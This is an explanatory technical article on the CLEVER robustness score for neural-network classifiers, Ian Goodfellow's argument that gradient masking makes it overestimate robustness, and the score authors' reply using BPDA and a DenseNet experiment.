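# Ian Goodfellow's gradient masking critique of the CLEVER robustness score

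## What is the CLEVER score, and what is it meant to estimate?

CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, is a score for neural networks that sort inputs into classes. It estimates the smallest change to a given input, such as a photograph, that would make the network change its answer. Eight researchers at MIT, UC Davis, IBM and Tencent published it in January 2018. That April, Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, objected that the score can be far too high when a network's gradients carry no useful information, and the researchers replied that he had misunderstood how the score works.

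### Adversarial examples and their bounds

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gives a different, wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) recounts the first findings. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, some adversarial examples were so close to the originals that the human eye could not tell them apart. The same example also often fooled several networks with different designs.

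The minimal adversarial perturbation is the size of the smallest change to a given input that alters the classifier's answer. Its value depends on the norm used to measure the change. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

Researchers usually can't compute the minimal perturbation of a large network exactly, because finding it means solving an optimisation problem that is typically non-convex and intractable, as Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) explain in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. They can bound it instead. An attack searches for an adversarial example, and if it finds one at distance 0.6, the minimal perturbation is at most 0.6. This is only an upper bound, because a better search might find one at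 0.1. A guarantee gives a lower bound by proving that no change up to some size alters the network's answer, whatever method produced the change. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, starts from the point that attacks give upper bounds, while security depends on lower ones.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced CLEVER in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018. They objected that researchers were grading networks by how well particular attacks did against them, because such a grade depends on the strength of the attack as well as the robustness of the network. A network trained on one attack's adversarial examples may resist that attack and still be vulnerable to another. They wanted a measure that didn't depend on any attack, and modeled it on the BLEU score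 for machine translation and the Inception score for generated images, which grade an output regardless of how a system produced it.

Chen (2018), in *How CLEVER is your neural network?*, a talk by one of CLEVER's co-authors, placed the score between two existing approaches. Testing against attacks gives no assurance about future ones. Exact formal verification does not depend on particular attacks, but it is computationally impractical for large networks. He recommended the score mainly for comparing a model before and after a change, to see whether it has become more robust.

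### The guarantee behind the score

Suppose a network assigns an input x₀ to class c, and an attacker wants to change the classification to another class j. The margin g(x) is the network's output for c minus its output for j. While the margin is positive, the output for c is higher, so the attacker has to reduce the margin to zero.

Suppose the margin cannot change faster than L per unit of distance. Then a change δ of size ‖δ‖ leaves a margin of at least

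g(x₀) − L‖δ‖,

and this stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than g(x₀)/L. With a margin of 2 and L = 4, no change smaller than 0.5 can make the rival win. A change of size 0.3 leaves a margin of at least 0.8. The true minimal perturbation may well be larger than 0.5, since the margin need not fall at its steepest rate all the way, but it cannot be smaller.

That ratio covers only one rival class, so a guarantee against every wrong answer uses the smallest ratio across all rival classes. The runner-up does not always have the smallest ratio. A second rival with a larger margin of 3 but L = 10 has a ratio of 0.3, below the first rival's 0.5.

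L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. For a smooth function, it equals the largest norm of the gradient (the list of slopes with respect to each input value) anywhere in the region. Which norm to use for the gradient depends on the norm that measures the change to the input. In a two-pixel image, for example, the margin might fall by 3 per unit of change in the first pixel and by 4 per unit in the second. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1 (L∞), the margin can fall by 0.1 times the sum of the slopes, or 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. If the straight-line distance may not exceed 0.1 (L2), the margin falls most when the attacker moves in the steepest downhill direction, and it falls by 0.1 times the gradient's length, or 0.1 × √(9 + 16) = 0.5. If the sizes of the changes may add up to no more than 0.1 (L1), the attacker does best by changing only the second pixel, and the margin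 falls by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

When a change to the input is measured in the p-norm, the gradient is measured in the dual q-norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. So 2 pairs with 2, and 1 pairs with ∞. The follow-up paper *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives a short proof. By the mean value theorem, the drop in the margin can be written as a gradient multiplied by the change, and by Hölder's inequality, this product never exceeds the q-norm of the gradient times the p-norm of the change.

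Much of this was already in Hein and Andriushchenko's paper, including the use of a local constant, the steepest rate of change within a ball of radius R around the input. They reasoned that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between them, so a constant for the whole input space would reflect only the sharp transitions. In their experiments, local constants were up to eight times smaller than global ones, and a smaller constant gives a larger guarantee.

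Because the argument applies only inside the ball, the full bound is the smaller of g(x₀)/L and R. If the constant of 4 in the example held only within a radius of 0.2, the guarantee would stop at 0.2. Enlarging the ball raises this cap, but it can also include steeper regions and so increase L.

Hein and Andriushchenko could use a formula to bound L for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, but the computation grows rapidly for deeper networks. Weng and colleagues extended the guarantee to networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. These units have a kink at zero, where no gradient exists, so the proof uses a one-sided slope instead.

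### From a theorem to an estimate

The theorem requires the true L, which is infeasible to compute for the networks people use. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reports that computing it exactly is NP-hard in general. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves that even a rough approximation is hard. CLEVER instead uses random samples to estimate L for a given input and rival class.

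1. Draw N_s points uniformly at random from the ball of radius R around the input.
2. At each point compute the gradient of the margin by backpropagation, the same chain-rule calculation that trains networks, and take its q-norm.
3. Keep the largest of these norms and discard the rest.
4. Repeat for N_b batches, which yields N_b maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its right end-point as the estimate of L.
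6. Return g(x₀)/L or R, whichever is smaller.

The original experiments used R = 5, N_b = 500 and N_s = 1024, which gives 512,000 sampled gradients for each estimate. The score against all wrong answers is the lowest result from running the procedure once for each wrong answer.

A simple way to estimate L would be to take the largest gradient norm in the whole sample, but that value can never exceed the true maximum over the ball and will usually fall short. L is in the denominator, so underestimating it makes the score too large, which is unsafe for something meant as a lower bound. CLEVER instead uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate past the largest value seen. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem says that if the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, converges to a non-trivial distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families.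 The Gumbel and Fréchet families have no upper limit, while the reverse Weibull family has a finite endpoint a. In the reverse Weibull family, the probability that a maximum falls below y is exp[−((a − y)/b)^c] for y less than a, and 1 otherwise, where b sets the spread and c the shape. CLEVER uses this family because a Lipschitz function has bounded gradients, and it estimates the endpoint from how the sampled maxima thin out near the top of their range.

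The guarantee therefore applies to the formula with the true L, whereas the CLEVER score uses an estimate of L. Weng and colleagues list strong theoretical guarantees among the score's advantages, which is accurate about the formula but easy to misread as a claim about the computed score. Elsewhere they more carefully call CLEVER an estimate of the lower bound. Goodfellow wrote that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Luo and colleagues, writing eight years after the CLEVER paper, likewise judge that such estimates scale well and are often tight but do not provide formal certificates.

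### What the original tests found

Weng and colleagues tested 11 networks. Four classified the handwritten digits of MNIST, and four classified the small colour images of CIFAR-10. Each set of four included a network with a single hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network (CNN), and two copies of the CNN with a defence added. One copy used defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, and the other used bounded ReLU, which caps each unit's activation. The remaining three networks were large ImageNet models: ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNet. For comparison, the researchers also ran two attacks, the iterative fast gradient sign method and Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack (CW). Both succeeded on every image that the networks had classified correctly, which gave an upper bound for each image on the smallest change that would fool the network.

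The averages below use the L2 norm. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, an attack succeeded if the model gave any wrong answer, while on ImageNet the model had to predict a randomly chosen class.

| Network | Average CLEVER score | Average CW distortion |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.819 | 1.113 |
| MNIST, CNN | 0.721 | 1.500 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.219 | 0.253 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 0.072 | 0.195 |
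| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 |
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 |

Average CLEVER scores were below the CW distortions in most of the paper's comparisons. Most scores in this table were between a third and nine-tenths of the CW distortion, which is large enough to be informative. An older estimator by Wood and Zhang, which uses slopes between pairs of points, did far worse, giving 9.6 for the MNIST CNN with random targets when the CW distortion was 2.0. The relative gap between CLEVER and CW was much larger under the L∞ norm, where ResNet-50 had a score of 0.002 and a CW distortion of 0.025.

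Adding defences also moved the score and the attack distortion in the same direction. Defensive distillation raised the CIFAR-10 CNN's score from 0.072 to 0.130 and its CW distortion from 0.195 to 0.285. Bounded ReLU lowered both. This is decent evidence that CLEVER can rank ordinary networks in roughly the order that a strong attack would. It is weaker evidence that the score is a lower bound on the minimal perturbation, because the CW distortion is only an upper bound. If the minimal perturbation were 0.1, a score of 0.3 would be too high to be a lower bound, but it would still fall below a CW distortion of 0.6.

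In an example from the project's code repository, huanzhang12's *CLEVER*, ResNet-50 correctly identifies a photograph of a bustard. The L2 score against the runner-up class, ptarmigan, is 0.132, and the CW attack makes the model predict ptarmigan with a change of 0.160. Against "pay-phone", the score is 0.612 and the attack needs a change of 0.820. Because the method samples at random, scores vary slightly from run to run.

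CLEVER's practical selling point was its speed. On one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, a batch of 1,024 gradients took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, 5.0 for ResNet-50 and 8.9 for Inception-v3. At those rates, 500 batches take about 24, 42 and 74 minutes. In the paper's experiments, 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score.

They also checked whether the batch maxima were compatible with a reverse Weibull distribution, as the method assumes. For each image they ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between a sample's distribution and a fitted curve. At the 5 per cent level, the test failed to reject the fit for at least 93 per cent of images in every setting, and for nearly all images in most settings. The ordinary form of this test rejects too rarely when the curve's parameters were estimated from the same data, but the fits do look good. Weng and colleagues concluded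 that the fitted end-point is a good estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.

That conclusion does not follow from the fit. The test compares the curve only with the sampled maxima, so it cannot detect larger gradients where no sample landed. An appendix to the same paper considers a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The input space splits into regions with a constant gradient in each, so the gradient norm takes only finitely many values. The chance that a draw gives a particular value is the share of the ball's volume that its regions occupy. If the steepest region fills one part in a hundred million, 512,000 draws miss it more than 99 per cent of the time. The maxima from everywhere else may still fit a reverse Weibull curve closely, with an end-point well below the true L.

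The samples cover the ball even more thinly in high dimensions. In a ball of radius R, the share of the volume within distance r of the centre is (r/R)^d, where d is the number of input values (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). With R = 5, fewer than one uniform draw in 10²⁶ lands within 4.9 of the image, while the CW attack on the CIFAR-10 CNN needed an average change of only 0.195. The samples therefore describe slopes near the surface of the ball, and the score relies on the slopes close to the image being no steeper. Scores barely change between 50 batches and 500, but this offers little reassurance, because a region small enough for 51,200 draws to miss will usually be missed by ten times as many.

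## How does Goodfellow argue that gradient masking makes the score too high?

In a note of 21 April 2018, Goodfellow argued that gradient masking, a common flaw in defences, inflates the score by making a network flat almost everywhere. Random sampling may miss the steepest regions of an ordinary network by bad luck, but in a masked network it almost never reaches the places where the network changes. He argued that someone relying on the score would not notice the problem.

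### Gradient masking in early 2018

Most strong attacks use the gradient to find which small change to each pixel would hurt the classifier most, make that change, and repeat. A defender can stop these attacks by making the gradient useless, even though the adversarial examples remain. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) called this gradient masking, or building a model that "does not have useful gradients". Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example. Its answer stays constant under small changes and then switches abruptly.

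They also showed why masking fails as a defence. An attacker can send inputs to the protected model, train a substitute network on its outputs, and use the substitute's gradients to find adversarial examples. The protected model misclassifies many of these too. In one experiment, they trained a network on adversarial examples with changes of 0.15 per pixel and attacked it with changes of 0.3. Attacks using the network's own gradients succeeded 10 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for attacks using a substitute's gradients.

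Gradient masking can arise unintentionally. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on examples from a one-step attack, which moves every pixel once in the direction the gradient indicates. One network classified 77 per cent of test images correctly under a one-step attack, but none under an iterative attack with the same limit on the change.

Gradient masking was a current concern when Goodfellow wrote. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, where CLEVER also appeared. All nine were claimed, but not proven, to be robust against attackers who know the whole network. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially.

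Some of the broken defences resembled the staircase in Goodfellow's note. Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to a coarser scale. Thermometer encoding, which Goodfellow had co-authored, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Its designers' own attack left a CIFAR-10 network with 50 per cent accuracy, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to zero under the same limit on changes to the image. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists gradient masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective but later fails.

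### The staircase

Goodfellow starts with an ordinary, fragile network and puts a rounding step in front of it:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c.

The staircase function rounds each pixel value up to the nearest multiple of 1/c. Goodfellow's figure uses c = 255, which matches the precision of an ordinary 8-bit image with values from 0 to 1. Such an image passes through unchanged, so the network gives the same answer, and an adversarial example stored as an 8-bit image still fools it. The staircase may even help the attacker, because each 8-bit pixel value sits at the edge of its step and the slightest increase rounds it up by a full 1/255.

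Between jumps the staircase is flat, so the gradient there is zero. A random point has zero probability of landing on a jump, so all 512,000 sampled gradients are zero, and so are the 500 batch maxima. Extreme value theory can't correct this, because identical maxima have no tail to extrapolate from. The estimate of L is therefore zero, the margin divided by L is infinite, and the score is capped at R. The original setting, R = 5, is more than 25 times the average CW distortion for the plain CIFAR-10 CNN.

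Goodfellow anticipates the objection that CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz continuous functions, and a jump has no finite slope. He therefore replaces each jump with a narrow ramp, whose slope is finite, so the theorem applies again. As the ramps get narrower, the true L grows and the true guarantee shrinks towards zero. The chance that any sample lands on a ramp also shrinks towards zero, so however many samples the user draws, narrow enough ramps make the score likely to be R.

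Goodfellow's argument covers only gradient masking that inflates the score by making the sampled gradients too small. His definition of masking also includes gradients that are noisy or point the wrong way. These can defeat an attack, but CLEVER uses only the size of the gradient, so a large, misleading gradient lowers the score. This kind of masking occurred in Gomes's masked networks, where the classifier's loss rose sharply close to the image and then fell again.

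### How narrow the ramps have to be

In Goodfellow's figure, the ramps fill a fifth of each step, and the caption gives a probability of four in five that a random point has zero derivative. That is correct for a single input value, but an image has thousands, each with its own staircase. The whole gradient is zero only if every value falls on a flat part of its staircase. Goodfellow does not work out what this means for an image classifier.

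Let δ be the fraction of each step that the ramp fills. In a ball of radius 5 around a CIFAR-10 image, a random point typically differs from the image by about 0.09 per pixel value, or 23 steps, so each value's position within a step is close to uniform and nearly independent of the others. With d input values, one sample has zero gradient with probability (1 − δ)^d, and N samples all have zero gradient with probability (1 − δ)^(dN).

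For d = 3,072 and δ = 1/5, the probability that a single sample misses the ramps is below 10⁻²⁹⁷. For a 50% chance that all 512,000 samples miss, δ must be about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. With c = 255, such a ramp is 1.7 × 10⁻¹² wide. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 0.5 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a network using 32-bit arithmetic would almost always skip over the ramp, making it a jump again. In 64-bit arithmetic it would still be a ramp.

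If a sampled point lands on a ramp, the slope there is 1/δ, which at this width is more than two billion. One such point is enough to bring the score down to almost zero, because the fitted end-point cannot lie below the largest gradient norm in the sample. So at this width the score is about as likely to be near zero as to be 5.

Wider ramps almost always lower the score. With the figure's δ of 1/5, about 614 of the 3,072 input values are on ramps in a typical sample, and the slope for each is five times what it was before. If the network is about equally sensitive to all the input values, the L2 norm of the gradient rises by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and the score falls by more than half. The staircase in the figure would therefore make an image classifier look less robust.

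Goodfellow adds that the function could be placed anywhere in the model, which strengthens his argument somewhat. If all information passes through one value inside the network, only that value has to miss the ramps, and δ can be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

The ramp argument is mathematically sound, so no fixed number of samples can bound L for every Lipschitz function. But it relies on a function that nobody is likely to build or train by accident. Actual jumps are the more practical danger because defences such as bit-depth reduction contain them, although the theorem doesn't cover functions with jumps.

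### Rounding and saturated units

Goodfellow next argues that on a digital computer every function is either constant or not Lipschitz continuous, because rounding makes its output change in jumps. If so, no real network meets the theorem's conditions, with or without a staircase.

Taken literally, this claim depends on how one defines the function between the inputs that a computer can store. A computer can store only finitely many inputs, so if the outputs are finite, the steepest slope between any two of those inputs is finite too, and the function is Lipschitz continuous over them. Jumps appear only if one also defines the function for the real numbers in between, for example by rounding each to the nearest stored number.

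Still, rounding can invalidate a guarantee. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2⁻²⁴ apart just above 0.5 and 2⁻²⁰ apart just above 8. If an input just above 0.5 moves to the next 32-bit number and the output, just above 8, does the same, the computed slope is 16, even where the exact function is almost flat. Goodfellow is right that a theorem about the exact network does not automatically hold for the program that runs it. Later work on floating-point soundness addresses this gap.

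Rounding does not necessarily make the sampled gradients zero. Backpropagation is a form of automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to the operations written in the program, such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs. Rounding is not one of those operations, so backpropagation does not differentiate the flat steps that rounding creates. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) proves that for networks with suitable bias terms in every layer, automatic differentiation gives the true derivative wherever one exists. However, the theorem covers derivatives with respect to the network's parameters, and CLEVER needs them with respect to the network's inputs.

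An example in the same paper supports Goodfellow's argument. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But standard software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to zero, so it returns a slope of 0 for this expression at x = 0. Lee and colleagues extended this error to every number a machine can store. Their program computes x plus a constant, but automatic differentiation returns an arbitrary wrong slope at each of those numbers. If that slope were zero and the program were placed in front of a network, every sampled gradient would be zero, even though the function has no jumps or ramps and its Lipschitz constant has not changed. The program would need about four billion terms in 32-bit arithmetic, so it is no more practical than the ramps.

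Saturated units are a more realistic problem. A sigmoid unit squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. If the input is extreme enough, the slope is too small for the computer to store, so it rounds the gradient through that unit to exactly zero.

Goodfellow's evidence for this is Brendel and Bethge's 2017 paper, *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. They reproduced a defence that deliberately pushes units towards the flat ends of their activation functions. In their sigmoid network, more than 98 per cent of gradient elements were exactly zero, and the entire gradient was zero for 97.9 per cent of images. The network kept 96.6 per cent accuracy under a one-step attack. When they calculated the gradient with less steep sigmoids, which barely changed the activations, the same attack cut accuracy to 1.7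 per cent.

This shows that numerical saturation can hide adversarial examples from an attack. It probably affects CLEVER as well, but Brendel and Bethge measured gradients at the images themselves. CLEVER's samples lie much further out, where some units may no longer be saturated. Goodfellow's note consists of an argument and one figure, and he did not compute a CLEVER score for this or any other trained network.

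### Whether the user would notice

Finally, Goodfellow argues that a user who gets a high CLEVER score can't tell whether the network is robust or the gradients have vanished. He concedes that a user who knows the cause may be able to remove it, for example by taking out the staircase before computing the score. But he argues that numerical errors are hard to anticipate or detect. Weng and colleagues later replied with BPDA, a remedy similar to taking out the staircase.

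The check Weng and colleagues recommend in the original paper would not detect a staircase. They suggest starting with a small number of batches, then trying two and four times as many, and stopping once the score settles. With a staircase, every run gives the same score, so it appears to have settled immediately.

Their software would probably still reveal total masking. The script that turns sampled gradients into scores, *clever.py* (Weng and Zhang, 2017), first divides the batch maxima by their spread. If all the maxima are zero, so is the spread, and the fit cannot work. When a fit fails, the script prints a message about "ill-conditioned samples" and uses the largest sampled value instead. It then divides the margin by that value without applying the cap, so the user should see an infinite score, which is hard to mistake for a good result. Partial masking is more dangerous because if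 the sampled gradients are too small but still vary smoothly, the curve can fit well and the score will look normal.

### Scores larger than known adversarial examples

Goodfellow could have found real examples in the CLEVER paper of scores that were too high. A score larger than the image's CW distortion is too high to be a lower bound.

On Inception-v3, Weng and colleagues found this for 25 per cent of images when the target was the least likely class, 23 per cent for random targets and 15 per cent for the runner-up. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the figure never exceeded 4 per cent. They point out that the excess on Inception-v3 was usually small. A small excess matters little for comparing networks, but it still invalidates a security guarantee. Inception-v3 had no added defence, so ordinary sampling error may be enough to explain these cases.

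In some settings even the average score was too high. The paper reports 33 pairs of averages for targeted attacks in the L2 norm, and in five of them the average score exceeds the average CW distortion. Since both averages cover the same images, at least one image in each of those five pairs must have a score that is too high.

| Network | Target | Average CLEVER score | Average CW distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
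| MNIST, CNN with bounded ReLU | Least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 |
| MNIST, CNN with bounded ReLU | Random | 2.565 | 1.923 |
| MNIST, CNN with bounded ReLU | Runner-up | 1.583 | 1.404 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 1.383 | 1.128 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.599 | 0.262 |

Masking is unlikely to explain the scores of the two networks with one hidden layer, because they use softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU with no upper limit. Their CIFAR-10 scores are also odd in that they barely differ between target classes. The average is 0.620 for the least likely class, 0.597 for a random class and 0.599 for the runner-up, while the CW distortion falls from 1.123 to 0.262. The margin over the runner-up is the smallest, so one would expect its score to be clearly lower. Weng and colleagues don't discuss this. Sampling error or a mistake in the experiment may be responsible.

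The bounded-ReLU network seems to fit Goodfellow's argument much better. For the least likely class, the same CNN without the bound had a score of 1.257 and a CW distortion of 2.377. With the bound, the CW distortion was almost the same, at 2.349, but the score rose to 3.312. Judged by the score, the network had become more than twice as robust, although the CW attack showed no gain. Weng and colleagues took the higher score as a sign that the defence worked.

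Flat activations could explain the difference. According to *JumpReLU* (2019), bounded ReLU is meant to dampen large signals so that a perturbation does not build up from layer to layer. Once a unit reaches its upper limit, its slope is zero. If many units are at their limits in most of the ball, most sampled gradients will be small, even if the network is steep in the few places where those units still respond to the input. Two other results fit this explanation. The bounded-ReLU network had the worst fit between its batch maxima and the reverse Weibull curve of all the MNIST networks, and it was the only MNIST or CIFAR-10 network whose score changed much with the number of batches. But Weng and colleagues did not compare the sampled gradients with the network's true local Lipschitz constant, so this explanation is still a guess.

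## What did CLEVER's authors answer, and does it meet the objection?

The researchers behind CLEVER replied in a short statement in their code repository and in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, a paper for the signal-processing conference GlobalSIP in November 2018. They showed how to get a sensible score when the user knows which layer masks the gradients, a case Goodfellow had largely conceded. They offered no way to detect masking the user doesn't know about.

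### The statement in the code repository

In the README of IBM's CLEVER repository, the researchers thank Goodfellow for the discussion but call his comments "inappropriate and not applicable to our paper". They say that CLEVER is a tool for network designers, who work in a "white-box" setting, with full access to the network's code and weights. They also reject his claim that every function on a digital computer behaves like a staircase, arguing that packages such as TensorFlow compute gradients by automatic differentiation. The README links to a longer exchange with Goodfellow on OpenReview, the site that hosts ICLR's reviews.

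They are right about ordinary rounding, which automatic differentiation ignores. But Goodfellow's practical example was a saturated sigmoid unit, where automatic differentiation does not help. The slope of a sigmoid with output σ is σ(1 − σ). If the unit's input is 20, σ is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which a 32-bit number rounds to exactly 1. The computed slope is then 1 × 0 = 0, and the chain rule multiplies every gradient that passes through the unit by zero.

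### Logits

In the GlobalSIP paper, Weng and colleagues respond to the point about saturation by saying that they always compute CLEVER from the logits, the network's raw outputs before a final softmax step turns them into probabilities. With two classes and logits of 40 and 0, the first class's probability differs from 1 by only 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the computer stores it as 1 and computes its slope as zero. The margin between the logits is still 40, and the softmax does not affect its gradient.

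Defensive distillation masks gradients by saturating the softmax, and the original tests suggest that CLEVER can handle this masking. On MNIST, Weng and colleagues gave the distilled CNN a score of 0.865 and the plain one 0.721, a rise of 20 per cent. The CW distortions were 1.548 and 1.500, a rise of 3 per cent. The score rose more than the distortion did, but it stayed far below the 5 that entirely flat gradients would produce.

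Goodfellow, however, was writing about units inside the network. The paper he cited, by Brendel and Bethge, covers saturation in both the softmax and the hidden units. In their ReLU network, the softmax saturated. The network kept 98.0 per cent accuracy under a one-step attack, but accuracy fell to 8.4 per cent when they scaled down the values entering the softmax. Using logits would avoid that problem. In their sigmoid network, the hidden units saturated, and a logit's gradient still has to pass through those units.

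The MNIST network with bounded ReLU is also a problem for this reply, because its average L2 scores exceeded the CW distortions. If the researchers always use logits, using them did not prevent those scores. The L∞ results for the least likely class are similar. Adding the bound raised the score from 0.090 to 0.257, while the CW distortion stayed at 0.601 and the distortion from the iterative fast gradient sign method fell from 0.313 to 0.276. Weng and colleagues do not discuss this network in their reply.

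### Random sampling

Some networks mask gradients only in a small region around each image. An attacker can get out of such a region by adding a little random noise before following the gradient. Weng and colleagues argue that CLEVER's random samples are likely to fall outside it too. This is plausible, because with R = 5 practically every sample lands well outside a flat patch of radius 0.1, and the gradients outside the patch may be normal. But they did not test CLEVER on a network of this kind.

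Sampling does not help with a staircase function, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere in the input space. Weng and colleagues accept this and describe non-differentiable layers as the remaining concern. Saturated hidden units could be another. If the units stay saturated throughout the ball around the image, random samples will all have the same zero gradient as the image.

### The white-box reply

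Weng and colleagues also say that Goodfellow's concerns apply to a black-box setting, in which the evaluator sees only the network's outputs. Such an evaluator has to estimate slopes by finite differences, moving the input slightly and dividing the change in the output by the size of the move. CLEVER uses backpropagation instead, so they argue that it avoids the numerical problems of those estimates.

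Goodfellow doesn't mention black-box evaluation or finite differences in his note. In his main example, he assumes exact derivatives and unlimited precision, and the exact derivative of a staircase function is zero between the jumps.

Finite differences can work better than exact derivatives here. With 255 steps per unit, raising a pixel value by 4/255 raises the staircase's output by exactly 4/255, so the estimated slope is 1, the same as without the staircase. A change of 0.0001 usually crosses no jump, so the output stays the same and the estimated slope is 0. Weng and colleagues incorrectly write that the estimated gradient "becomes infinite" because the output is unlikely to change.

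Their better point is that a designer who uses the score knows about any rounding step they have put in front of the network and can allow for it. But designers can also mask gradients by accident, and they often misjudge their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the designers had tried attacks adapted to those defences. Masking may not have been the cause each time, but the results show that full access to a network does not guarantee that its designers will find its weaknesses.

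### Adding BPDA to CLEVER

The main reply is to use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues had devised for attacks. BPDA runs the masking layer as usual when computing the network's output, but replaces it with a smooth function when computing gradients. Rounding and image compression leave an image looking much the same, so their replacement can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

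Suppose a preprocessing step rounds a pixel value of 0.63 up to 0.7, and the network's margin has a slope of 3 at 0.7. The rounding step has a slope of 0 at 0.63, so by the chain rule the whole system has a slope of 3 × 0 = 0. BPDA treats the rounding step as having a slope of 1, so it gives 3 × 1 = 3.

For a network with an input transformation h, CLEVER with BPDA works as follows:

1. Draw a random point x from the ball around the image.
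2. Apply the transformation to get x̂ = h(x).
3. Run the network on x̂ and backpropagate the margin to x̂, stopping before h.
4. Record the q-norm of this gradient as the sample for x.
5. Find the batch maxima, fit the reverse Weibull distribution and compute the score as before.

The researchers added this procedure to their software on 6 August 2018. The user has to specify bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression or PNG compression in the command that collects the gradients. The user therefore has to know that masking is present and where it comes from.

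### The DenseNet experiment

Weng and colleagues tested the method on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network trained on ImageNet. They chose 100 validation images at random, skipped any that the network misclassified, and computed L2 scores for three target classes per image. They used 200 batches of 1,024 samples.

One transformation reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 by setting the lower five bits to zero. This is a coarse version of Goodfellow's staircase, with eight levels. The other transformation was JPEG compression at quality 75.

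| Target class | No transformation | 3-bit colour | JPEG | CW distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The scores fell by 22 to 28 per cent with 3-bit colour and by 19 to 22 per cent with JPEG. So once the user applies BPDA, a known masking layer no longer inflates the score. Weng and colleagues conclude that the two transformations do not make the network more robust.

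That conclusion is probably right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Here BPDA treats the transformation as the identity when calculating gradients, so the recorded gradients are those of the original DenseNet at slightly different points. Similar scores were therefore likely whether or not the transformation helped. Even if JPEG compression removed most of an attacker's changes, the score would not reflect that. Athalye and colleagues provide better evidence. They attacked an ImageNet classifier protected by these and similar transformations, and reduced its accuracy to zero even with the strongest one.

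It is also unclear why the scores fell, because the paper does not report margins and slopes separately. Coarser images may have smaller margins. Rounding also spreads the samples over a wider region, which can contain steeper slopes. If R was 5, as in the original experiments, 3-bit rounding would leave a typical sample at a distance of about 14 from the rounded image.

Weng and colleagues did not run CLEVER without BPDA on the transformed networks, so they did not measure the score inflation that BPDA is supposed to remove. Without BPDA, the software might have failed to return a gradient for these layers, but the user would at least have noticed. They also had no exact minimal perturbation to compare with the scores. They give one CW distortion per target class, without separate figures for the transformed networks.

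### Why BPDA suits attacks better than bounds

Athalye and colleagues describe BPDA gradients as slightly inaccurate but still useful over many steps of an attack. An attacker can also run the finished image through the real network, and if the network misclassifies it, the attack has worked, however rough the gradients were. CLEVER has no such check. It estimates L from the size of the largest gradients, so an error in their size directly affects the score.

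The assumption that h(x) is close to x is also much rougher than it looks. An ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so with pixel values between 0 and 1, setting the lower five bits to zero moves a typical image by about 27 in the L2 norm. This is far more than the average CW distortion for the runner-up class, which was 0.206.

An attacker can exploit the rounding. 3-bit reduction turns a colour value of 31 out of 255 into 0 but leaves 32 unchanged, so raising a value from 31 to 32 changes the network's input by 32 levels. If the attacker does this to sixteen values, the image changes by only 0.016 in the L2 norm, but the network's input changes by 0.50. If colour values are evenly spread, about 8,000 values in each image are one level below such a jump. Not every such change will fool the network, but a guarantee for the network alone would not carry over to the network with rounding in front.

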